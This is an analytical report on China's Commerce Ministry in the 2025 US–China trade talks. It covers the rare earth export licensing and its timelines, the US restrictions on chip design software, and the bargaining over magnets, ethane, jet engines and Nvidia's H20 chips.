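# China's Ministry of Commerce in the 2025 US–China trade talks over chips and rare earths

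## Who negotiated for China, and what could the Commerce Ministry grant or withhold?

In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to more than 100%. Between May and October their negotiators met five times, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, to bring those tariffs down. China had also started in April to require export licences for seven rare earths, including metals used in heat-resistant magnets, and some car factories abroad ran short. In May the US government restricted sales to China of the software that engineers use to design chips. Each side now controlled something the other badly needed, and much of the negotiation was also about who would get export licences and how soon.

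China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) both supplied the official who negotiated at the working level and issued the rare earth licences. Washington split those jobs between two departments. The Treasury secretary led the talks, while a bureau of the Commerce Department issued export licences. The Commerce secretary joined only the London round.

### The negotiators

Vice Premier He Lifeng headed the Chinese delegation. When the Commerce Ministry announced the Malaysian round in October 2025, it listed his membership in the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, before his government post. His party rank places him above any minister, which is useful because the talks cover tariffs, shipping, drug control and export controls, and no single ministry runs all of those. He is the only Chinese representative listed in the White House's *Joint Statement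 on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

Li Chenggang did the detailed work and briefed the press. According to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed him international trade representative and vice minister of commerce on 16 April 2025. The Geneva talks were less than four weeks away. He replaced Wang Shouwen, who had helped negotiate the 2020 US–China trade deal, as Bodeen (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Reuters' *In surprise move, Beijing appoints WTO envoy as new trade negotiator* (2025) presented the change as unexpected, but Li came directly from the post of ambassador to the World Trade Organization and had been an assistant commerce minister during Donald Trump's first term.

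The title "vice minister" also understates Li Chenggang's rank. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the trade representative's job carries full ministerial rank and covers all of China's trade talks, and that Li was expected to assist He Lifeng in those with the United States. In London, Li announced that the two sides had agreed on a framework in principle. In Kuala Lumpur, he told reporters that the Americans had stated their position in a tough manner and that China had held firm, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. reach basic consensuses* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called him "unhinged" at a public event that October, according to Malay Mail's *China formalises removal of Li Chenggang from WTO role* (2025).

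Wang Wentao, the commerce minister and head of Li's ministry, joined the delegation in London. The three Chinese officials met Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick there, Fortune (2025) reported. Bessent and Greer were regular participants in the talks. Lutnick's department runs US export controls, and an analyst interviewed at the time by CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, read his addition as a sign that the priorities of the talks had shifted toward those controls. The analyst also said that Lutnick played a larger role at the end of the meeting because Bessent had to leave early for a hearing in Congress.

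He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer were still the principals on a video call on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). In September 2026 the State Council upgraded Li's title to international trade representative "of China"; his earlier title had tied the post to the Ministry of Commerce. The newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報) said in *李成鋼職銜「升格」 利於協調各部門* (2026) that the new title would help him coordinate different departments and make him more clearly equal in rank to his American counterpart. In 2025 Li was still negotiating as a ministry official, and the concessions he could most readily offer were those his own ministry controlled.

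### Why magnets matter

The rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but uncommon in rich deposits. They are so chemically similar that separating them is difficult. Magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The strongest magnets in wide use combine neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength in hot places, such as the motor of an electric car.

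Carmakers need these magnets for drive motors and for many smaller motors, such as those in power steering. Chipmakers need them in the machines that move silicon wafers precisely, and the data centres that buy the chips use them too. Arms makers put them in aircraft and guided weapons. The magnets are a small part of the cost of all these products. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), so a buyer would pay several times the price. But a carmaker cannot finish a car without its motor magnets, and in the short run nobody outside China could make enough of them.

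The IEA found that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered permanent magnets, up from about half of those magnets in 2005. Its refining share has since slipped, to 85% in 2025 on the IEA's newer count and 84% according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, after the United States opened new projects and Malaysia raised its output. The magnet share probably matters most for leverage over a carmaker, because a new mine in Nevada or Australia does little for a motor factory if the ore still has to go to China to be made into magnets.

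### Announcement No. 18

On 2 April 2025 President Trump signed the order imposing what he called reciprocal tariffs. Two days later MOFCOM and China's customs administration issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which immediately put seven rare earths under export control: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, is not among them.

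For each element, the controls cover the metal, named alloys, oxides, compounds and mixtures, and "targets", the plates and tubes from which manufacturers deposit thin films, including in chipmaking. They also cover three magnet materials, as finished magnets or powder: samarium-cobalt, neodymium-iron-boron containing terbium, and neodymium-iron-boron containing dysprosium. Terbium and dysprosium make neodymium magnets more resistant to heat. The announcement does not require an export licence for neodymium magnets without these additives.

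The announcement requires exporters to obtain a licence wherever the buyer is. It does not ban exports or name any country. MOFCOM cites national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation as its grounds, and does not mention tariffs. Few people outside the Chinese government took that at face value. The Reuters explainer *China is restricting mineral exports. How does its export control system work?* (Jackson, 2025) described the listing as part of China's retaliation, and the timing makes that hard to dispute. A ban would have been a public act against the United States, and China would have had to reverse it publicly too. Licensing let China tighten or relax supply to each buyer without changing the rule.

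MOFCOM added the seven elements to the list with the State Council's approval, and removing them would presumably have needed a decision at the same level. The ministry decides most individual applications itself.

### One order of magnets

If an American carmaker wants dysprosium magnets from a factory in Zhejiang province, on China's east coast, the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets the export procedure. The regulation covers dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) and has been in force since 1 December 2024.

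Zhou (2026), a lawyer who advises European buyers, explains that only the Chinese exporter can apply, not the carmaker, but the exporter depends on its customer for much of the file. It needs the contract, a technical description or test report on the magnets, identity papers for its own managers, and documents certifying the end user and the end use. The end user must also promise not to change the use or pass the goods to a third party without MOFCOM's permission. The ministry may also ask for a certificate from the end user's own government, and for "other materials" that the regulation does not list. Since the magnets may go to a motor manufacturer before they reach the carmaker, the documents have to trace them through the supply chain. Jackson reported that some importers stopped buying from China rather than hand over such information. Their reluctance is understandable, because a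 few thousand such files would give the ministry a fairly good idea of who depends on Chinese magnets, and for what.

The Zhejiang factory applies through MOFCOM's online platform and sends paper copies to the provincial commerce department, which forwards complete applications to Beijing. MOFCOM's Bureau of Industry, Security, Import and Export Control receives them there, according to trade lawyers Ludwikowski and Christensen (2025) in *China Expands Export Controls on Rare Earths, Magnets, and High-Tech Materials*. The bureau may consult other ministries. Jackson counted at least five officials in up to three agencies involved in a single decision.

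MOFCOM then has 45 working days to grant or refuse the licence. This is a softer deadline than it sounds, because officials have several lawful ways to stretch it:

- The count starts when the ministry accepts the application, not when the exporter sends it. Zhou lists incomplete or inconsistent files among the most frequent causes of delay.
- Time that officials spend on classifying the goods, asking experts or inspecting the exporter or end user does not count.
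- If the export has a "significant impact" on national security or national interests, MOFCOM must refer it to the State Council, or to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Then there is no time limit at all. The ministry does not say in advance which exports qualify.
- There is also no limit if the buyer is on MOFCOM's watchlist of importers and end users who failed to cooperate with its checks.

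Industry sources told Jackson that in practice a licence took two to three months or longer. One trader expected getting one to be "especially hard" for American clients during the trade war.

Even the basic limit of 45 working days would have let MOFCOM leave every application from April 2025 unanswered through the Geneva round and its aftermath without missing a legal deadline. Forty-five working days is nine weeks, not counting holidays. An application accepted on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, would have fallen due in the second week of June, when the two delegations were meeting in London. The rules alone cannot establish whether the ministry held applications back on purpose, and a new licensing system with many first-time applicants would have been slow anyway.

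Officials can also decide faster, since the regulation doesn't require them to use the full 45 days. MOFCOM has since spoken of a "green channel" for exports to the European Union. A negotiator can therefore offer speed. The ministry gives up little by deciding faster, needs no change in the law to do it, and can slow down again the following month.

If MOFCOM approves, the factory receives a single-item licence, which covers one shipment of one product to one end user and is valid for at most a year. The carmaker's next order needs a new application. The regulation also provides for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years and became important in the autumn. At the port, the exporter shows the licence, states in the customs declaration that the magnets are a controlled item and gives their control number. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they can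 question it and ask MOFCOM to classify the goods, and the magnets stay in port until the officers have an answer. The ministry can suspend a licence in use if the circumstances behind it change, and revoke it if it finds a significant security risk.

MOFCOM can also prohibit exports of a particular item to a particular country or company, with approval from the State Council and, in some cases, the military commission. It did not use this harsher power in Announcement No. 18.

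### The American counterpart

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, does comparable work. It decides which US goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for which recipients. It usually does this through published regulations, but it can also do it by letter.

BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* allows the bureau to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military user in China or one of a few other countries. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give such notice or direct someone else to. The notice may be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. Lawyers call the result an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives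 it, and BIS does not have to publish it.

In late May 2025 BIS sent such letters to the three main suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens of Germany, whose EDA business also falls under US rules. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacturing, which can't be done by hand for a modern chip with billions of transistors. American and European firms dominate the market, so China's chip designers depended on foreign software roughly as American carmakers depended on Chinese magnets.

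BIS had traditionally used such letters to stop sales to particular customers, but these covered every customer in China, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis observed in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). Chinese firms could keep running programs already installed on their computers, but the suppliers could no longer send updates or patches. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial guidance for the year the same day (Synopsys, 2025). BIS can lift this kind of restriction as quietly as it imposed it, by sending the same company another notice. So by the time the delegations reached London, both governments had controls that officials could loosen quickly for selected firms without rewriting any published rule.

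### The five rounds

| Dates (2025) | City | For China | For the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May | Geneva | He Lifeng, Li Chenggang, Vice Finance Minister Liao Min | Bessent, Greer | Temporary cut in the triple-digit tariffs |
| 9–10 June | London | He Lifeng, Wang Wentao, Li Chenggang | Bessent, Lutnick, Greer | Framework in principle for carrying out the Geneva terms |
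| 28–29 July | Stockholm | He Lifeng, Li Chenggang | Bessent, Greer | Another 90 days of the tariff truce, from 12 August |
| 14–15 September | Madrid | He Lifeng, Li Chenggang | Bessent, Greer | Framework on the ownership of TikTok's US business |
| 25–26 October | Kuala Lumpur | He Lifeng, Li Chenggang | Bessent, Greer | "Basic consensuses", subject to approval in each capital |

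## How did rare earth licences come to be exchanged for chip design software?

### What China promised in Geneva

After two days of talks in Geneva, the two governments issued a joint statement on 12 May 2025. The United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own on American goods from 125% to 10%. Part of each cut would lapse after 90 days unless they extended it.

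Besides its commitments on tariffs, China promised to end or suspend "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States since April 2, 2025" (*Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations*, American Presidency Project, 2025). The statement does not list these countermeasures, and there were several candidates. The law firm White & Case (2025) counted new antidumping investigations, an antimonopoly investigation of DuPont's Chinese business, the rare earth controls, and the addition of dozens of American companies to two Chinese blacklists. On 14 May MOFCOM suspended the April blacklistings for 90 days but left the rare earth controls in force.

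A Reuters reporter asked about them at MOFCOM's press conference the next day. The ministry's spokeswoman, He Yongqian, replied that she had nothing to offer at that moment. Two weeks later, at the press conference on 29 May, CNBC asked under what conditions China would cancel or suspend the controls. She answered that controlling dual-use items was common international practice.

Washington thought China had already agreed to drop its limits on critical minerals. On 30 May Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who had negotiated in Geneva, counted them among the countermeasures China had promised to remove, Adnkronos' *Tariffs* (2025) reported. He said China had lifted its tariffs but was slow to remove the other measures. He called this "slow rolling" and "completely unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025).

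Beijing denied that the controls were countermeasures. A Foreign Ministry spokesman described them as non-discriminatory and aimed at no particular country, in remarks carried by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, in *China affirms rare-earth export controls align with international practices* (2025). The state news agency Xinhua explicitly rejected the label "tactical countermeasure" in a Beijing Review article (2025).

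Beijing has the better case on the wording alone. The promise covers measures "against the United States", while Announcement No. 18, which created the controls, applies to buyers everywhere. The phrase could naturally refer to the blacklistings alone, since those named American companies. The circumstances, however, favour Washington. China imposed the controls two days after the American tariff order, on the same day as its own retaliatory tariff and the first of the blacklistings, and 2 April is an odd starting date for the clause if it was never meant to cover them. He Yongqian could also have settled the matter on 15 May by saying that the controls fell outside the agreement, but she did not. Most likely, the negotiators left the phrase vague because they could not agree on a list or had no time to write one.

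### Were the first licences late?

The dispute would have mattered less if licences had come quickly. If MOFCOM accepted the first applications on Monday 7 April and counted that day towards its limit of 45 working days, the 45th day was Wednesday 11 June, the day after the London talks ended. This count leaves out the Chinese holidays of 1 to 5 May and Monday 2 June, but includes Sunday 27 April, a working day that made up for part of the May holiday.

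So no application was overdue when Greer complained on 30 May or when the delegations met in London, even if the ministry had not answered any. MOFCOM could still have been delaying on purpose, because officials were free to decide sooner and in some cases did. In its question of 15 May, Reuters mentioned magnet makers that had already obtained licences, and on 7 June the ministry said it had approved "a certain number" of applications, according to China Daily's *China approves some rare earth export applications* (2025).

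On 11 June, the magnet maker JL MAG became the first Chinese company to announce a licence covering the United States. Several competitors had already received approval for other markets, according to the summary of Caixin's *Beijing Gives Magnet-Maker Green Light to Export Rare Earths to U.S* (2025). The timing could reflect a political decision to release American orders once the London talks had succeeded, but it could equally reflect officials using all the time they had, since 11 June was the 45th working day. The shortage affected buyers both in and outside the United States. Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week in May, parts makers in Europe reported stoppages, and Suzuki reportedly suspended production of a small car in Japan.

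### Washington adds restrictions of its own

On 13 May, the day after the Geneva statement, BIS published *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which covered the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend AI chips. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use, store or service an item subject to those rules while knowing that someone has broken them, or is about to, in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on machines that depend on American technology, so someone involved had probably needed a BIS licence. It said companies using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D should presume a violation unless they could confirm that the right permissions existed. Penalties could include prison, though BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

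BIS's announcement had been blunter, saying that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported. Taken literally, that included a Chinese company using a Chinese chip in China. MOFCOM protested within two days and later called American chip controls a breach of the Geneva consensus. The joint statement supports this complaint even less than Washington's complaint about rare earths, since every American commitment in it concerns tariffs.

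In late May the Trump administration imposed more restrictions, this time to get something in return. BIS sent its letters on EDA software to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May and to Synopsys on 29 May. It cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis. The Commerce Department also began to require licences for ethane, a component of natural gas used to make plastics. Loaded tankers sat idle at American ports, and the government told one company that it intended to refuse the licence, Bloomberg reported in Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. The department imposed new approval requirements or revoked existing licences for some jet engine technology and nuclear materials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would start revoking the visas of Chinese students, more than 275,000 of whom were at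 American campuses.

The official justifications were about security. The ethane producer Energy Transfer said the department had told it that China might use ethane in its strategy of combining military and civilian industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different account on CNBC on 11 June, saying that China had used rare earth magnets as leverage and the United States had to respond with leverage of its own, which was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". That reads as an admission that the restrictions were there to be traded. According to Transport Topics, the department imposed some of them without telling officials at other agencies who would normally take part.

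Accounts differ on who started this. Axios' *U.S., China reach "framework" to activate Geneva trade deal* put the Ascend guidance first, then an angry Chinese reaction, then reports that China was restricting rare earths. *London Calling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the late-May restrictions as a response to the rare earth controls that China had kept since April. CSIS's order fits the trade figures better, because China's magnet exports had already fallen by half in April, weeks before the guidance. The guidance may still have made MOFCOM less willing to hurry.

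### From accusation to a phone call

President Trump posted on 30 May that China had "totally violated" its agreement with the United States. MOFCOM replied on 2 June that China had cancelled or suspended its tariffs and non-tariff measures as promised, while the United States had introduced new restrictions. It listed the AI chip guidance, the halt to sales of chip design software and the plan to revoke student visas. It said these "seriously violate the consensus" reached in Geneva (translation in Bodeen, 2025, *China slams U.S. for ‘exacerbating the uncertainty’*). The ministry promised unspecified "resolute and forceful measures" to protect China's interests.

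Trump and Xi Jinping spoke for about an hour and a half on 5 June. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, reproduced both governments' accounts in *Xi and Trump have a call*. In the Chinese account, Xi said that China had carried out the Geneva agreement and that the United States should "remove the negative measures taken against China". That account did not mention rare earths. Trump wrote that there "should no longer be any questions respecting the complexity of Rare Earth products", but did not mention export controls. Each government left out what it might have to concede. Trump did add that Lutnick would join the next round, and he told reporters that Chinese students were welcome.

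The call gave the negotiators a basis for the London talks. Lutnick told Axios that Chinese officials quoted from it several times there. By then the two sides had spent on the quarrel about 30 of the 90 days they had set in Geneva.

### The London framework

The talks ended late on 10 June with what both sides called a framework for carrying out the Geneva agreement. They did not publish the framework, and officials said little about it on the record. Li Chenggang confirmed an agreement in principle. Lutnick said that rare earths were a fundamental part of it and that the United States would remove measures it had imposed in response, without saying which. He said China would approve the licences first and the United States would then ease its own export restrictions, according to Lawless and Moritsugu (2025), in *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*. Trump wrote that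 China would supply "full magnets" up front and that Chinese students could keep coming. On 12 June MOFCOM said only that it would "continue to enhance" its review of applications that met the rules, according to Xinhua's *China to enhance review, approval of rare-earth export license applications* (2025).

The more specific terms come from two people briefed on the talks, who spoke anonymously to Reuters for *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved* (Chen, Potkin, Freifeld and colleagues, 2025). According to one of them, tens of thousands of applications were pending, and China promised to speed up those for American manufacturers outside the defence industry. The licences would last six months. China also offered a "green channel" to speed up approvals for American companies it trusted. Both people said that China had made no commitment on the specialised magnets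 that US military suppliers need for fighter jets and missiles. The fast track did not cover samarium, which is used in some of these magnets.

These accounts of a secret text are anonymous and deserve some caution, but other evidence supports them. Quartz's *The U.S.-China deal on rare-earth mineral exports has a time limit* noted that the Wall Street Journal separately heard about the six-month limit from its own sources. The exclusion of military buyers fits MOFCOM's public statements, in which it referred to civilian demand, and JL MAG made a point of saying that it did no military business.

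The six-month limit was half the maximum that Chinese rules allow for a single-item licence. A carmaker that got its licence in June would have to reapply by December, when MOFCOM could slow approval if relations had soured. The Journal's sources said this was the limit's purpose. People familiar with Washington's plans told Bloomberg that if China failed to approve the licences, the administration was ready to tighten its controls on jet engine parts or act against Huawei again.

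### Carrying it out

Neither side did much in public for two weeks. Lutnick then said the two governments had signed the deal on 24 June, and a White House official called it an "additional understanding" about "expediting rare earths shipments to the US again", according to RTHK's *US reaches rare earth deal with China* (2025).

MOFCOM's statement of 27 June is the closest thing to an official text of the exchange. The ministry said China would review and approve eligible applications for controlled items "in accordance with the law", and "in turn" the United States would lift a series of restrictive measures, as Fortune (2025) quoted it. It did not name rare earths or say which American measures it meant. Because it promised only to process applications, which was already its job, the ministry could still maintain that the controls were a matter of law and non-proliferation. But the words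 "in turn" publicly linked its approvals to American concessions, after it had spent two months denying that the controls were a countermeasure.

BIS withdrew its letters on 2 July. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens announced that the restrictions were gone, and Siemens had restored its Chinese customers' access by the following day (Hemmelgarn, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). The software restrictions had lasted 40 days at Cadence and Siemens and 34 at Synopsys. BIS also released ethane producers from their licence requirement, but told one of them, Enterprise Products, that all its other export rules still applied (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025). The American manufacturer GE Aerospace got permission to resume shipping jet engines to China (Chen and Woo, *China navigates delicate US truce while affirming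 trade consensus*).

On 4 July MOFCOM confirmed that it was approving licence applications and that the United States had taken "corresponding steps" and informed China of them. According to China Daily, the ministry was responding to reports about EDA software, ethane and aircraft engines. Those reports did not cover nuclear materials or the Ascend guidance. The guidance was never part of the leverage Bloomberg described, so there is no particular reason to expect that Washington offered it.

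The table lists what each side gave. Sharing a row does not mean that two items were traded for each other, because nobody has published a list that links one concession to another.

| What China gave | What the United States gave |
|---|---|
| Faster decisions on export licences for rare earths and magnets | An end to the new licence requirements for EDA software |
| Six-month licences for civilian manufacturers in the United States (unnamed sources) | An end to the new licence requirements for ethane, and permission for GE Aerospace to ship jet engines |
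| A "green channel" for trusted American companies (unnamed sources) | Continued access to American universities for Chinese students |

Everything in the right-hand column reversed a step that Washington had taken or threatened since the Geneva talks. The United States got faster licences in exchange for withdrawing restrictions that were a few weeks old, which left it roughly where it had been in mid-May. Apart from the idle tankers and interrupted software sales, it lost little compared with that point. But the deal was a retreat from Washington's own reading of Geneva, under which China had to suspend or remove the rare earth controls. In London the Americans accepted quicker decisions under controls that stayed in force. CSIS took China's refusal to scrap them as a sign of its growing confidence in using such chokepoints.

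### Did the magnets arrive?

Chinese customs figures show that rare earth magnet exports rebounded fairly quickly from their May low. China exported a little over 2,600 tonnes to all countries in April 2025, half as much as in March, according to Caixin's summary. In May the total fell to 1,238 tonnes, of which only 46 went to the United States. In June it rose to 3,188 tonnes, including 353 for the United States, according to Profit's *China’s rare earth magnet exports to U.S. jump 660% in June* (2025). The June total was still 38% lower than a year earlier. Shipments to the United States reached 619 tonnes in July, more than thirteen times the May figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025).

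These numbers are also some evidence of deliberate delay. From May to June, shipments to the United States grew more than sevenfold while those to the rest of the world grew about two and a half times, raising the American share of China's magnet exports from just under 4% to 11%. If MOFCOM had simply been working through a backlog, exports to all countries should have recovered at roughly the same rate. American orders therefore probably waited longer than others before the London talks, or moved faster after them. Two months of data cannot prove this, particularly since shipments to the United States were only 46 tonnes in May and a few large orders could distort the growth rate.

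The figures include neodymium magnets without terbium or dysprosium, which need no licence, so they can't be used to work out exactly how many licences MOFCOM granted. But they show that China moved first, as Lutnick had said it must. American imports of magnets were already recovering in June, and BIS withdrew its software letters only in July.

The recovery was also narrower than the magnet figures suggest. Yttrium, another of the seven controlled metals, goes into coatings that protect jet engines from heat. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to the United States fell by about 75% in 2025 and began to recover only in March 2026, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

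## Did the bargaining extend to US controls on AI chips?

The restrictions on software, ethane and jet engines that Washington lifted in July 2025 were only a few weeks old. Its controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, date from 2022, when the Biden administration curbed sales of the most advanced chips to China. Washington later added chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and some products made abroad with American technology, according to Gan and Liu in *US and China agree on plan to ease export controls*. By mid-2025 the Trump administration had also prepared, but not announced, new measures against Chinese technology companies. All of these can be called "chip controls", and officials often didn't say which they meant.

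### What Washington offered in London

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the American offer publicly on 9 June, the day the London talks began. He told CNBC that he expected a handshake, after which "any export controls from the U.S. will be eased" and China would release rare earths in volume. He excluded the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff". Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reported that this exclusion covered the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier US limits on sales to China. Transport Topics' *Trump Voices Optimism as China Talks Stretch to Day Two* reported that President Trump, asked the same day about lifting export curbs, answered only "we'll see".

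Hassett probably meant "any export controls" narrowly. Gulf Daily News took him to mean recently imposed controls, and the only chip-related restriction that Washington is known to have lifted under the London framework was the recent one on design software. Bloomberg reported explicitly in Transport Topics that the effective ban on high-end AI chips was not up for negotiation in London, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged the administration to drop it.

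Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, Bessent replied that it had "done just the opposite" and cited the restriction on the H20.

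### The H20 reversal

The US government had imposed that restriction in April. It told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The restriction lasted about three months. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it the licences.

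The next day, senior officials linked the decision to rare earths. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). On CNBC he added that the Americans had told the Chinese "we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). Bessent now described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again whether there was a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic", as Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reported.

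MOFCOM gave a different account on 18 July, the day after the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, received Huang in Beijing. It said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since "taken the initiative" to announce H20 sales, as translated in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025). The ministry then asked Washington to lift more restrictions and complained again about the guidance on Huawei's chips. It treated the H20 as separate from the London framework but did not deny that the two sides had discussed it.

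Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts. If Washington had acted on its own, China owed nothing for the H20 and could keep asking for concessions. American officials faced angry members of Congress from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. Officials could defend the decision more easily if it had helped secure magnets than if it looked like a favour to Nvidia.

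The evidence from June favours MOFCOM. Hassett had excluded the H20 from the offer, and Bessent had cited the restriction to show that chips were not up for negotiation. Bessent's later claim that he had used the restriction in Geneva also conflicts with Bloomberg's report that export controls were not on the table there. Magnet shipments to the United States were already recovering in June, weeks before Nvidia's announcement. Beijing's later conduct also supports MOFCOM's account. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025), by October Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from using the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, which would be odd if it had granted export licences to get them.

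American officials also gave reasons for the sale unrelated to magnets. Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Bessent then said the United States could negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025).

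That is hard to reconcile with the supercomputer warning in April. Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had already asked Lutnick why, if the chips had been helping Beijing develop harmful AI capabilities in April, the administration was removing the controls three months later. Their letter was published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025).

The H20 was probably not a term of the London framework, and American officials probably attached it to the magnets deal afterwards. They may have told the Chinese about it between the signing on 24 June and Nvidia's announcement, which would fit Lutnick's "we told them". Trump may also have been more receptive to Huang because he wanted to keep magnets flowing, and Fortune judged that Chinese pressure likely played a role. But nobody has produced evidence that MOFCOM approved any licence in return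 for the chip.

### High-bandwidth memory and Blackwell

China seems to have wanted access to high-bandwidth memory more. This fast memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, and without enough of it, Huawei and other Chinese companies struggle to build their own AI chips. On 10 August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to relax its controls on the memory, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025).

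The report relies on unnamed people who described conversations with outside experts, so it doesn't establish that He Lifeng or Li Chenggang brought up memory chips in the talks. The White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment. The request would make sense, though, and Bloomberg wrote in a July article republished by TechCentral that China might push for further concessions on export controls.

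Bessent and Lutnick's case for selling the H20 counts against selling memory, because buying H20s keeps Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, whereas memory would help Huawei to replace Nvidia. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes a comment that relaxing the controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip manufacturer. Washington does not appear to have granted the request. High-bandwidth memory still had its own entry on the US control list in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

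Trump praised Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips, the day before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and hinted that the two might discuss it. After the meeting he told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). He said they had discussed chips in general, and that China would be talking to Nvidia and others about "taking chips". By then it was also uncertain whether Beijing would let its companies buy the chips that Washington had already agreed to sell.

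### The controls that Washington held back

In June, Bloomberg had reported that US officials were preparing two measures and debating how to time them so as not to disrupt the talks. One was a set of possible sanctions on large Chinese technology companies, which had been under consideration for months. The other was a rule that would extend existing restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

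On 28 July, as the Stockholm round opened, the Financial Times reported that Washington had frozen new restrictions on technology exports to China to protect the talks and help Trump get a meeting with Xi. It said BIS had been under instructions for some months to avoid tough moves. The newspaper cited eight people, including current and former US officials, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) gives the same reasons for the freeze.

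Eight sources are a fairly solid basis for an anonymous report, and others at the Commerce Department later gave a similar account. Current and former officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that export controls had taken a back seat to trade negotiations. They also described disorder, which may explain some of the quiet at BIS. The National Security Council, which used to drive export control policy, had lost much of its expertise, and licence approvals had almost stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications pending. The backlog was hardly a concession to Beijing, since a stalled application keeps American chips and tools away from Chinese buyers.

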